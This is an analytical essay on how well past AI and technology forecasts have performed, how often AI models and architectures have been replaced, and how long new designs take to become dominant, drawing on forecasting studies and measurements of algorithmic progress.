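These five milestones were not chosen at random from the roadmap's 111 dated milestones, so they don't give its accuracy rate, but they show that it erred in both directions. The roadmap also warned that progress would be slow without much more federal money, which was a poor forecast for language. From 2020 the National Science Foundation set up a series of AI institutes, typically with about $20 million each over five years, which were far smaller than the centres Gil and Selman had asked for. The language milestones still came early because companies paid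 for the work. Gil and Selman's forecast that AI would still be "far from" general intelligence is not due until 2039, though researchers already dispute it.

### Studies of long-range accuracy

A few researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They extracted 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided", from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by a US Army intelligence officer.

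Kott and Perconti recruited ten assessors, all senior Army scientists with doctorates, who each scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a complete system, offered it for sale or put it to experimental use. It did not have to be in wide service, because armies often don't buy new technology until there is a war. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

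The average score was 0.76, which is high for forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead. It was 0.87 for the 38 information forecasts (sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare) and 0.65 for the 43 physical ones (weapons, armour and vehicles). A gap this size is unlikely to be due to chance. When Kott and Perconti counted a score of at least 0.5 as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones (p = 0.004).

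But 0.76 overstates how much a planner could have known in the 1990s. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, which probably removed some of the worst forecasts. They also reworded "X may be possible if Z succeeds" as "X will be available", so the scores don't measure how well the forecasters judged their own uncertainty. Some forecasts were easy, such as those about laser-guided weapons, which had existed since the 1960s. The study also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge are just as serious a failure for a military planner. For AI, this omission is the larger problem, because a list of forecasts from 2000 could score very well without including anything like the transformer.

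Other studies that Kott and Perconti review give very different figures. Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more. Much of the gap between that 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% comes from the scoring rule. Fye's group counted a forecast as a success only if the event fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, Gil and Selman set the textbook milestone in 2019 for 2034, a horizon of 15 years. Fye's rule allows 4.5 years on either side, so the milestone would have to be reached between about mid-2029 and mid-2038. Language models reached it around 2024, which is too early to pass Fye's test but counts as true under Kott and Perconti's rule, which accepts early arrival. Fye's rule is better for choosing a date, but Kott and Perconti's is enough for deciding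 which research to fund.

Albright's 2002 review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found the same split between fields. He judged about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, and fewer than half of those in other fields. He attributed the difference to computers already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. This explanation also fits the robotics and language milestones, though the Fifth Generation project shows the risk of relying on it. Its planners could have extrapolated the price of computing, but no such trend existed for machine translation.

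A smaller study scored 18 scenarios about mental health care 30 years after they were forecast. The forecasters had expected nine to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13 of the 18 (72%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is only modest evidence of skill.

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the field for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that past exercises teach us very little. Most forecasts made ten or more years ahead were too imprecise to judge. Few of the rest came with probabilities, and hardly any study compared them with a simple baseline, such as assuming nothing would change. Without a baseline, a score of 76% could reflect skill or easy questions. He also pointed out that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since many would have retired before anyone checked.

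In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked experts for the probability of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years, such as a particular country acquiring nuclear weapons or changing its borders. The longest forecasts had come due by 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Tetlock and colleagues, compares the forecasts with what happened. Specialists did better than well-informed generalists on nuclear weapons but no better on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened.

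Some events are partly predictable 25 years ahead, but Tetlock's team chose slow-moving ones to give the forecasters a fair chance. Most countries don't acquire nuclear weapons in any given 25 years, so "no change" is a strong starting point. It would have been a very poor forecast for AI in each recent decade because the field changed so much.

### How error grows with the horizon

Forecasters who have a measured trend can estimate how wrong they are likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using the cost histories of 53 technologies. They repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the data from before it, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

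Cost trends differ between technologies. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive, and for decades experts' forecasts of its cost were too low by roughly a factor of three. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

In Farmer and Lafond's model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

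y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is that year's random shock, with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so if a factory fire raises the cost by 10% this year, next year's cost starts from the higher level. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from past costs and adds it τ times to the latest y.

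The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and since they are independent, their variances add up to K²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, because the forecaster averaged it from only m past yearly changes. That average has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The total variance of the error is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m)

A hypothetical technology costs $100 today. Its cost has fallen by about 10% a year (0.10 in logarithms), with yearly shocks of K = 0.15. The forecaster has data on 20 years of past changes.

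| | 5 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | $61 | $14 |
| Variance of the error | 0.0225 × (5 + 1.25) = 0.14 | 0.0225 × (20 + 20) = 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.375 | 0.95 |
| 80% interval | $38 to $98 | $4 to $46 |

Extending the horizon from five years to twenty increases the standard deviation about two and a half times, because the drift is estimated. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the standard deviation would only double. The top of the 80% interval is 2.6 times the bottom at five years and more than eleven times the bottom at twenty.

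Expressing the same error in years is more useful for a roadmap. Costs fall by 0.10 a year, so a standard deviation of 0.375 is almost four years of progress, and 0.95 is about nine and a half. A planner who expects this technology to cost $14 in twenty years should not be surprised if it reaches that price ten years earlier or later.

A forecast can be useful even if its margin of error is wide. Farmer and Lafond used the price history of solar panels and the behaviour of other technologies to calculate that there was only about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also fitted a version of the model in which one year's shock partly carries over into the next, which makes the errors in long-range forecasts larger.

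This formula applies to the unit cost of a technology that already exists. A similar calculation might work for the price of computing power. Nobody can use the formula to estimate the errors in predicting when a new architecture will be invented, because there are no yearly measurements leading up to an invention. Those errors are probably larger than the errors in forecasting costs.

### Predictions of human-level AI

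In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. To test the field's reputation for such forecasts, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 257 statements about AI's future in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and to those that had already failed.

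Repeated predictions that human-level AI is twenty years away don't alone show bad faith, or even bad reasoning. Somebody who honestly believed that it had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year would give a median forecast of twenty years in 1970, in 1990 and in 2010. Some forecasters may still have chosen "twenty years" for the reason commonly given, that it is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it.

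The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks, because any list of failures compiled by 2012 contains mostly short-range forecasts. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by then only if it named a date less than 22 years ahead, so a prediction for 2050 would not be on the list.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, re-examined the collection in 2015 and found that people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. This could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Public statements have a similar selection problem, since a researcher who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to announce it, so the collection is better evidence of what people said in public than of what the field believed.

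### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts of benchmark scores have instead mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and others. Participants predicted the best score that any AI would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of that forecast.

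A reader's comment under the article makes the forecast error look smaller. The test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The experts still underestimated the pace of progress, but one quarter's test of 15 problems gives only a noisy estimate of their error.

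The Forecasting Research Institute had already reported in September 2025 that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. In the same tournament, held in 2022, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political and economic questions, where it is usually accurate to assume that little will change, and that habit probably made their AI forecasts worse.

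The *AI 2027* scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It described AI taking over most AI research during 2027, sooner than several of its authors' own median forecasts. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measured quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had the best AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the actual figure was about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

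The AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions, and could have been generous with the qualitative ones. But they published specific numbers and reported within a year that they had missed them, which hardly any of the roadmap writers did. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the 32 months from publication to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 49, ending in the spring of 2029. This estimate is rough because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development, and a shortfall in 2025 gives little information about whether that will happen.

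Benchmarks also measure something narrower than the goals in the older plans. A model's score can double in a few months, while the robotics roadmap's driving goal required vehicles to handle every town, including roadworks and bad weather. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how quickly test scores will rise while overestimating how quickly working products will arrive. Language products, however, also came early. Well before 2034, hundreds of millions of people were using the conversational abilities that Gil and Selman expected in that year.

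## How often has one generation of AI replaced another?

Since 2020 OpenAI has replaced its flagship numbered model three times, and developers have made at least two major changes in training method. Over the same six years the transformer has remained the standard design for language models. A base rate for "the next generation" therefore depends on whether a forecaster counts new flagship models, new training methods or new designs.

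### Model generations

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (AFP, 2026). The gaps are about 34, 29 and 13 months, or a little over two years on average.

The gaps seem to be shrinking, but that depends heavily on how OpenAI named its models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, gives GPT-4 a score of 126 and GPT-5 a score of 150. o3-pro had already reached 147.5 in June 2025, so about nine-tenths of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came out under other names. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost 12 points more than GPT-5, but OpenAI didn't give it a new whole number. If OpenAI had used the name "GPT-5" for o1, its reasoning model of December 2024, the three gaps would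 have been about 34, 21 and 21 months.

GPT-3 is harder to place on the same scale. There is no single objective measure of long-term improvement, so Epoch AI compared the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 using the benchmarks prominent in each period. It found dramatic gains at both steps, which suggests that the names mark real advances but doesn't show whether the steps were equal.

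Another way to count model generations is to measure how long each top model keeps its lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year and that the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

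The seven-week pace partly reflects competition between laboratories. In Epoch AI's table of record-holders, nine of the 17 changes passed the lead from one company to another, and in the other eight a new OpenAI model replaced an earlier one. Laboratories held the lead for a median of about 11 weeks at a time, and OpenAI held it for 80% of the days between the first change and the last.

Some of the changes were too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by scoring 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2, but the 90% interval for GPT-4 ran from 121 to 130. The last change appears in only one of two Epoch AI tables. In that table, Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by 162.5 to 161.7, while in the other it fell just short, by 161.0 to 161.3.

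As far as outsiders know, every model that held the lead was a transformer, so none of the 17 changes involved a new architecture, though they do include a shift in training method. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among models without reasoning training has risen by only 6 points a year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without reasoning training in February 2025, scored five points below o1, which was two months older. A forecaster who watched only for new architectures would have missed the introduction of reasoning training, which more than doubled the rate of progress on this index.

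### Lists of architectures and paradigms

The switch from recurrent networks to transformers is the only time one neural network design has replaced another as the standard for language modelling. Before recurrent networks took over in the 2010s, the usual language model was a table of how often short sequences of words occurred, not a neural network. Because there has been only one such replacement, there is no interval between replacements to measure, only the time since 2017 without another.

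Image systems add one clear replacement and one partial one, bringing the total to two clear and one partial. Around 2021, diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, displaced generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Transformers also spread into image recognition from 2020, but they did not fully replace the older convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters.

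Most published lists are looser than this. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* names six landmarks in the development of today's language models. The table adds the gaps between them and classifies each one by level.

| Landmark | Date | Years since the one before | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | – | Paradigm |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) | 1967 | 8 to 17 | Architecture |
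| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 43 | Paradigm |
| Transformer | 2017 | 7 | Architecture |
| Training on human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | 5 | Training method |
| Written-out reasoning, more compute at run time | 2024 | 2 | Training method |

The four gaps between exact dates are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Nobody collected the landmarks by the same rule for every decade, so the shrinking gaps are not reliable evidence of acceleration. With a consistent rule, the pattern would be stronger evidence, because four unequal gaps in random order would be in descending order only one time in 24.

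The average gap in any such list is the time from the first entry to the last, divided by the number of steps between them, so adding entries in between lowers it. The four steps from 1967 to 2024 span 57 years, an average of about 14 years each. Three plausible additions are the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation (the algorithm engineers still use to adjust a network's weights), the convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits in 1989, and the LSTM of 1997. The gaps then become 19, 3, 8, 13, 7, 5 and 2 years. The average drops to about eight years, and most of the neat acceleration disappears.

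Removing entries changes the answer just as easily. The last two landmarks are changes in how developers train and run transformers. Without them, the gaps between the exact dates are 43 and 7 years, and the last remaining landmark has had no successor in the nine years so far. On that list, progress sped up once and then, if anything, slowed down.

People also list recent events more readily because they remember them in finer detail. Somebody writing in 1990 could have listed the perceptron of 1958, Hopfield networks in 1982, Boltzmann machines in 1985 and backpropagation in 1986. The gaps of 24, 3 and 1 years would have shown the same acceleration, just before two decades in which neural networks were a minority interest. Few people outside the field would now put Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines on a short list. One or both of the entries for 2022 and 2024 will likely seem minor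 by 2050.

Alexander argues that the time between advances stays about constant, because new ideas get harder to find as a field matures but the number of researchers grows, and the two effects roughly cancel. He doesn't claim that his list shows acceleration, but his own dates fit a constant interval poorly. The longer list fits better, but its seven gaps, of between 2 and 19 years, would also fit many other theories.

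Vasant Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* uses broader categories and counts four paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and pre-trained models. Each of the first three was replaced because of a specific bottleneck. Machine learning removed the need to extract rules from experts, but people still had to turn raw data into features by hand, such as by recording an MRI scan as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver". Deep learning networks learned the features themselves, but each task still needed a new model, and a pneumonia predictor trained at one hospital might fail at the next. Pre-trained models carry knowledge from one task to another.

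Dhar dates expert systems from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s but gives no clear starting dates for deep learning or pre-trained models. Reasonable choices are 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. With these dates, his three shifts come about 23, 24 and 8 years after the previous paradigm began. He deliberately leaves out the earlier game-playing search programs, which would add a fourth shift.

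Nello Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* examines the proceedings of AI's longest-running conference series for changes in the success stories that researchers hold up as models of good work. This is a better method than recalling landmarks, since the proceedings include work that led nowhere. Cristianini treats the rise of data-driven machine learning as one transition, where Dhar finds three. The field has therefore changed its basic approach either once or three times in roughly sixty years, depending on whether deep learning and pre-trained models count as new approaches or as better ways to learn from data.

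### Two attempts to measure the rate

A longer list with an explicit method might avoid some of these choices. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024, with each one's year, parent designs, main components and field of use. The number of new architectures per year peaked at 16 in 2017, the year of the transformer, and at 19 in 2021, when diffusion models and systems that link images to text were spreading.

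Spiro's counts average just under ten new architectures a year. Their variance is nearly three times what it would be if architectures appeared independently at a steady rate. New designs in this catalogue seem to come in bursts, often as variations on one successful idea.

Spiro also makes the more ambitious claim that the field is running out of new architectures. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the running total and got a ceiling of about 142. By that estimate, the field had reached 88% of the ceiling by 2024, and researchers would only ever name about 17 more architectures. The fit is very close (R² = 0.994), but many curves fit running totals closely, because such totals are smooth and always rise. A catalogue of well-known names also thins out towards the end, because recent designs have had less time to become well known, and this alone could flatten the curve. Spiro's list may therefore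 undercount recent designs, whereas a short list of landmarks tends to overcount them.

The choice of architectures matters here too, and Spiro, an independent researcher working alone, gives no rule for which ones qualify. He dates the last new variant of the recurrent network to 2015 and reads this as an extinction two years before the transformer's rise. But the Mogrifier LSTM, published in 2019, and xLSTM, published in 2024, are both recurrent networks. His paper also analyses 935 experiments in which researchers removed or changed one component of a network. A language model extracted 795 of these from published papers, and 15% of them showed an improvement, compared with none of the 140 he collected by hand. The count of architectures doesn't use these experiments, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the whole paper.

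Spiro counts new designs, and most of the 125 never displaced anything, so ten new architectures a year is compatible with one replacement in a decade. His finding that separate groups kept inventing the same components is more useful to a forecaster. By his count, five groups came up with attention independently, or four if he requires different fields and no shared authors. He admits that researchers read one another's work, so these counts are upper limits. Still, a shift is less likely to depend on one particular person if several groups are close to the idea behind it.

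*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers a much longer period by looking outside AI. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family is all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement only if, in the worst case, it made the work grow more slowly with the size of the problem. None of the AI lists has a strict, checkable rule like this.

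The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, and about half of the families got little or no faster. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because a later method made an impractical problem feasible. One example is arranging data in a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible. The obvious method takes exponentially longer as the data grows. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a far faster one, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one faster still. As of 2021 no exact method had beaten theirs, so a forecaster who extrapolated in 1972 from the latest gap between improvements would have been wrong for half a century.

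Sherry and Thompson also find no general acceleration. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. It may have fallen because some algorithms were already the best possible, because researchers had already made the easy improvements, or because they had moved to approximate methods.

The algorithms Sherry and Thompson studied are guaranteed to give exact answers, so their replacement rates don't transfer to neural networks. For instance, a method whose work grew with the square of the input size had only a 0.5% chance each year of being replaced by one whose work grew in proportion to the input size. The work done by attention also grows with the square of the input size, but engineers can accept an approximation to it if the model still works well. The pattern of large, infrequent improvements probably does carry over.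 Sherry and Thompson contrast it with hardware, which improved fairly smoothly.

### Measuring a shift by the compute it saves

Much of the trouble with these lists is that they count a minor refinement and the transformer equally. Advances can instead be compared by how much compute they save, so a new design that matches the old one's performance with half the compute is twice as good. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe how OpenAI's Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied this idea to image recognition and found that, by 2019, developers could match the 2012 model AlexNet with one forty-fourth of its training compute.

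The compute a new design saves over an old one depends on the performance level at which they are compared. At a low level, the old design can match the new one with a modest amount of extra compute, so the saving looks small. At a high level, the old design might never match it, and the saving becomes very large. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice of level alone can change the measured pace of progress about tenfold. They instead fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred published systems, and estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

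Overall, roughly 45% of the progress in image recognition came from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study. These shares changed over time. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to a convolutional network called ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to a larger system called BiT-L.

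Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and that the transformer contributed a factor of 60. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain the rest of the gain by experiment. They trained three kinds of small network: an LSTM of the sort available before the transformer, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer with four post-2017 improvements removed. They compared how much compute each needed to predict text equally well.

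The later improvements helped surprisingly little. Most reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from the LSTM, predicts a total saving of 21.7 times. At this small scale, the fully modern network saved only 7.9 times over the LSTM, far less than 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains by varying the scale. In each design, the error (above a floor that no model can get below) falls as a power of compute, C. It is aC^(−α) for the LSTM and bC^(−β) for the transformer, and β is larger, so the transformer's error falls faster. Setting the errors equal gives the factor by which the transformer cuts the compute needed:

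f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Because β is larger than α, the exponent is positive and the saving grows with C. The published growth rates imply an exponent of about 0.35, so every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's saving. At compute levels typical of 2017, the saving is a factor of about 77. At the 2023 level, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it is a factor of 352, even for an early transformer with an inefficient training recipe.

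Combining this with the other changes gives a total gain of about 3,360 times by 2023. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated using logarithms. The logarithm of 352 is 72% of the logarithm of 3,360, so by this measure one architectural shift accounts for nearly three-quarters of eleven years of progress. Another 16% comes from the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of training text. The other changes account for the remaining 12%.

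These percentages are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from there to the scale of 2023, where a small error in the exponent becomes a large error in the saving. When they made the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. Better training data could explain part of the difference, and another researcher, Whitfill, has argued that Ho's figure may be about ten times too high.

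If the main result holds, even a steady trend in algorithmic efficiency can mislead a forecaster. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which each word passes through only part of the network. Developers train each model with more compute than the last and change nothing else. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A chart with the LSTM as its baseline would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even though only the amount of compute had changed.

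One can also count shifts by size, measured by how much compute they save. The figures below are from Gundlach and colleagues, who take the reasoning-model figure from an estimate by Ho and Berg and the mixture-of-experts figure from earlier studies.

| Change | Level | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | Architecture | About 77 times at 2017 scale, 352 times at 2023 scale |
| Conventional to reasoning models | Training method | About 10 times, but with higher running costs |
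| Better balance of network size and text | Training method | 3.7 times at 2023 scale |
| Mixture of experts | Variant of the transformer | About 2 times |
| Better normalization or optimizer | Refinement | Less than 2 times each |

If a shift must bring at least a 50-fold saving, there has been one since 2012. A 5-fold threshold gives two, and a 3-fold threshold gives three. The threshold is still a choice, but it is explicit and would apply equally to future changes. Only the top entry is an architectural change as large as people usually mean when they predict the end of the transformer.

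However, this measure misses some advances. Training on human feedback produced today's chatbots, but it would score zero in this table because it did not reduce the compute needed to train a language model to a given accuracy at predicting text.

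## How long does a new architecture take to become dominant?

The *adoption lag* is the time from the first publication of an idea to the system that makes it dominant. Lists of AI landmarks mostly give publication dates. They list the transformer under 2017, but most people first used one through ChatGPT, at the end of 2022. A forecaster who expects somebody to invent a new design in 2035 has to add the lag to estimate when that design will become dominant.

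### Six breakthroughs and the age of their ingredients

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to explain why AI had taken so long. For six well-known successes, he compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset.

| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Its age in years | Dataset | Its age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
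| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, mainly from Wikipedia | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognizes objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
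| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Average | | 18 | | Under 3 |

Breakthroughs came soon after the datasets they used, but not soon after the algorithms, so Wissner-Gross suggested that data had been the limiting factor. On this view, good published algorithms often go unused until somebody collects the right data. He thought that prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

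The 18-year average is less informative than it looks. Subtracting each algorithm's age from the date of its breakthrough shows that all six algorithms appeared between 1983 and 1992. Later breakthroughs therefore have longer lags, from 10 years in 1994 to more than 20 in 2014 and 2015. If Wissner-Gross had written in 2005, with only the first three cases, his average would have been under 14 years.

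The ages also depend on which paper counts as the origin. Wissner-Gross dates the convolutional network to 1989. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, trace it to Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 work, which would make the algorithm behind GoogLeNet 34 years old. One could equally count from AlexNet, the 2012 network that GoogLeNet improved on, which would give a lag of two years.

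The short lags for datasets could also arise if data had no influence on when breakthroughs happen. If researchers in some field replaced their standard dataset every five years, a breakthrough at a random moment would use a dataset that was two and a half years old on average. Researchers also build datasets for methods they already believe in, and CIFAR-10 came partly from its creators' commitment to neural networks. Souza and colleagues describe how Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main advocates of neural networks, had summer-school students label small photographs in 2008. The result was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images that a laptop could handle. Alex Krizhevsky, who helped create it, then used it to develop AlexNet.

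Wissner-Gross's list contains only successes. To show that good data brings breakthroughs, he would also need to consider datasets that led to no breakthrough and algorithms that failed despite good data. One such dataset may be a 2006 collection of 80 million small images, over fifty times as many as the ImageNet set in his table. It produced no comparable breakthrough, but its labels were unreliable, so it may not count as the high-quality data he specified.

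The table's most serious omission is compute. It gives no age for the hundreds of custom chess chips that Deep Blue used to search about 200 million positions a second. Souza and colleagues conclude that shortages of computing power and data held deep learning back until about 2010.

Language models provide a good test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of that text came from web pages gathered between 2016 and 2019, which fits the pattern of young datasets. But Wissner-Gross himself says that Google had gathered six times as many tokens in 2005. Much of that text was probably of poor quality, and the two projects may have counted tokens differently. Even so, a shortage of text can't explain most of the 15-year wait.

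Wissner-Gross wrote in 2016 that the algorithms and hardware for passing human exams "in a few years" might already exist. His timing was good, since language models were passing professional exams by 2023. But those models used the transformer, a design published a year after his essay, and far more compute than anyone had used in 2016. The older LSTM might in principle have passed the exams too, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it would have needed hundreds of times as much compute as a transformer.

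In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, Jack Morris argues that each big advance in language models opened up a new source of data. AlexNet used labelled images, transformers used the text of the web, human-feedback training used people's ratings, and reasoning models used programs that check answers. He notes that researchers spent about a year adjusting a rival design until it matched a transformer trained on the same data. This suggests that data limits how good a model can get, but the architecture can still determine how much compute that takes.

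Beren Millidge (2025) takes a more moderate position in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, treating compute, algorithms and data as separate causes and crediting data with a large part of recent "algorithmic" gains. The balance among these causes can also change over time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalls that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field lacked ideas, but that after GPT-3 he knew exactly how he would use one (quoted in Willison, 2024).

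### Cases since 2015

The next table adds three recent cases and two older designs for comparison. The last column measures the time from an earlier form of the same idea, as Wissner-Gross often did.

| Idea | First paper | System that made it dominant | Lag | Lag from an older ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years | 32 (Fukushima's network, 1980) |
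| LSTM | 1997 | Google's neural translation system, 2016 | 19 years | 26 (simple recurrent network, 1990) |
| Diffusion model | March 2015 | Public image generators, 2022 | 7 years | 27 (wake-sleep algorithm, 1995) |
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020, or ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3 or 5 years | 17 or 19 (neural language model, 2003) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | Reasoning models, September 2024 | Under 3 years | 32 (policy-gradient learning, 1992) |

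The transformer spent its first three years getting bigger. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained their large translation model on eight graphics chips in three and a half days, using 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so its total was

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

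Training GPT-3 took roughly 14,000 times as much computation as training the original transformer. The eight chips that trained the transformer in 2017 would have needed about 130 years to train GPT-3. The design changed little over the same period, and Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 nearly the same architecture as GPT-2.

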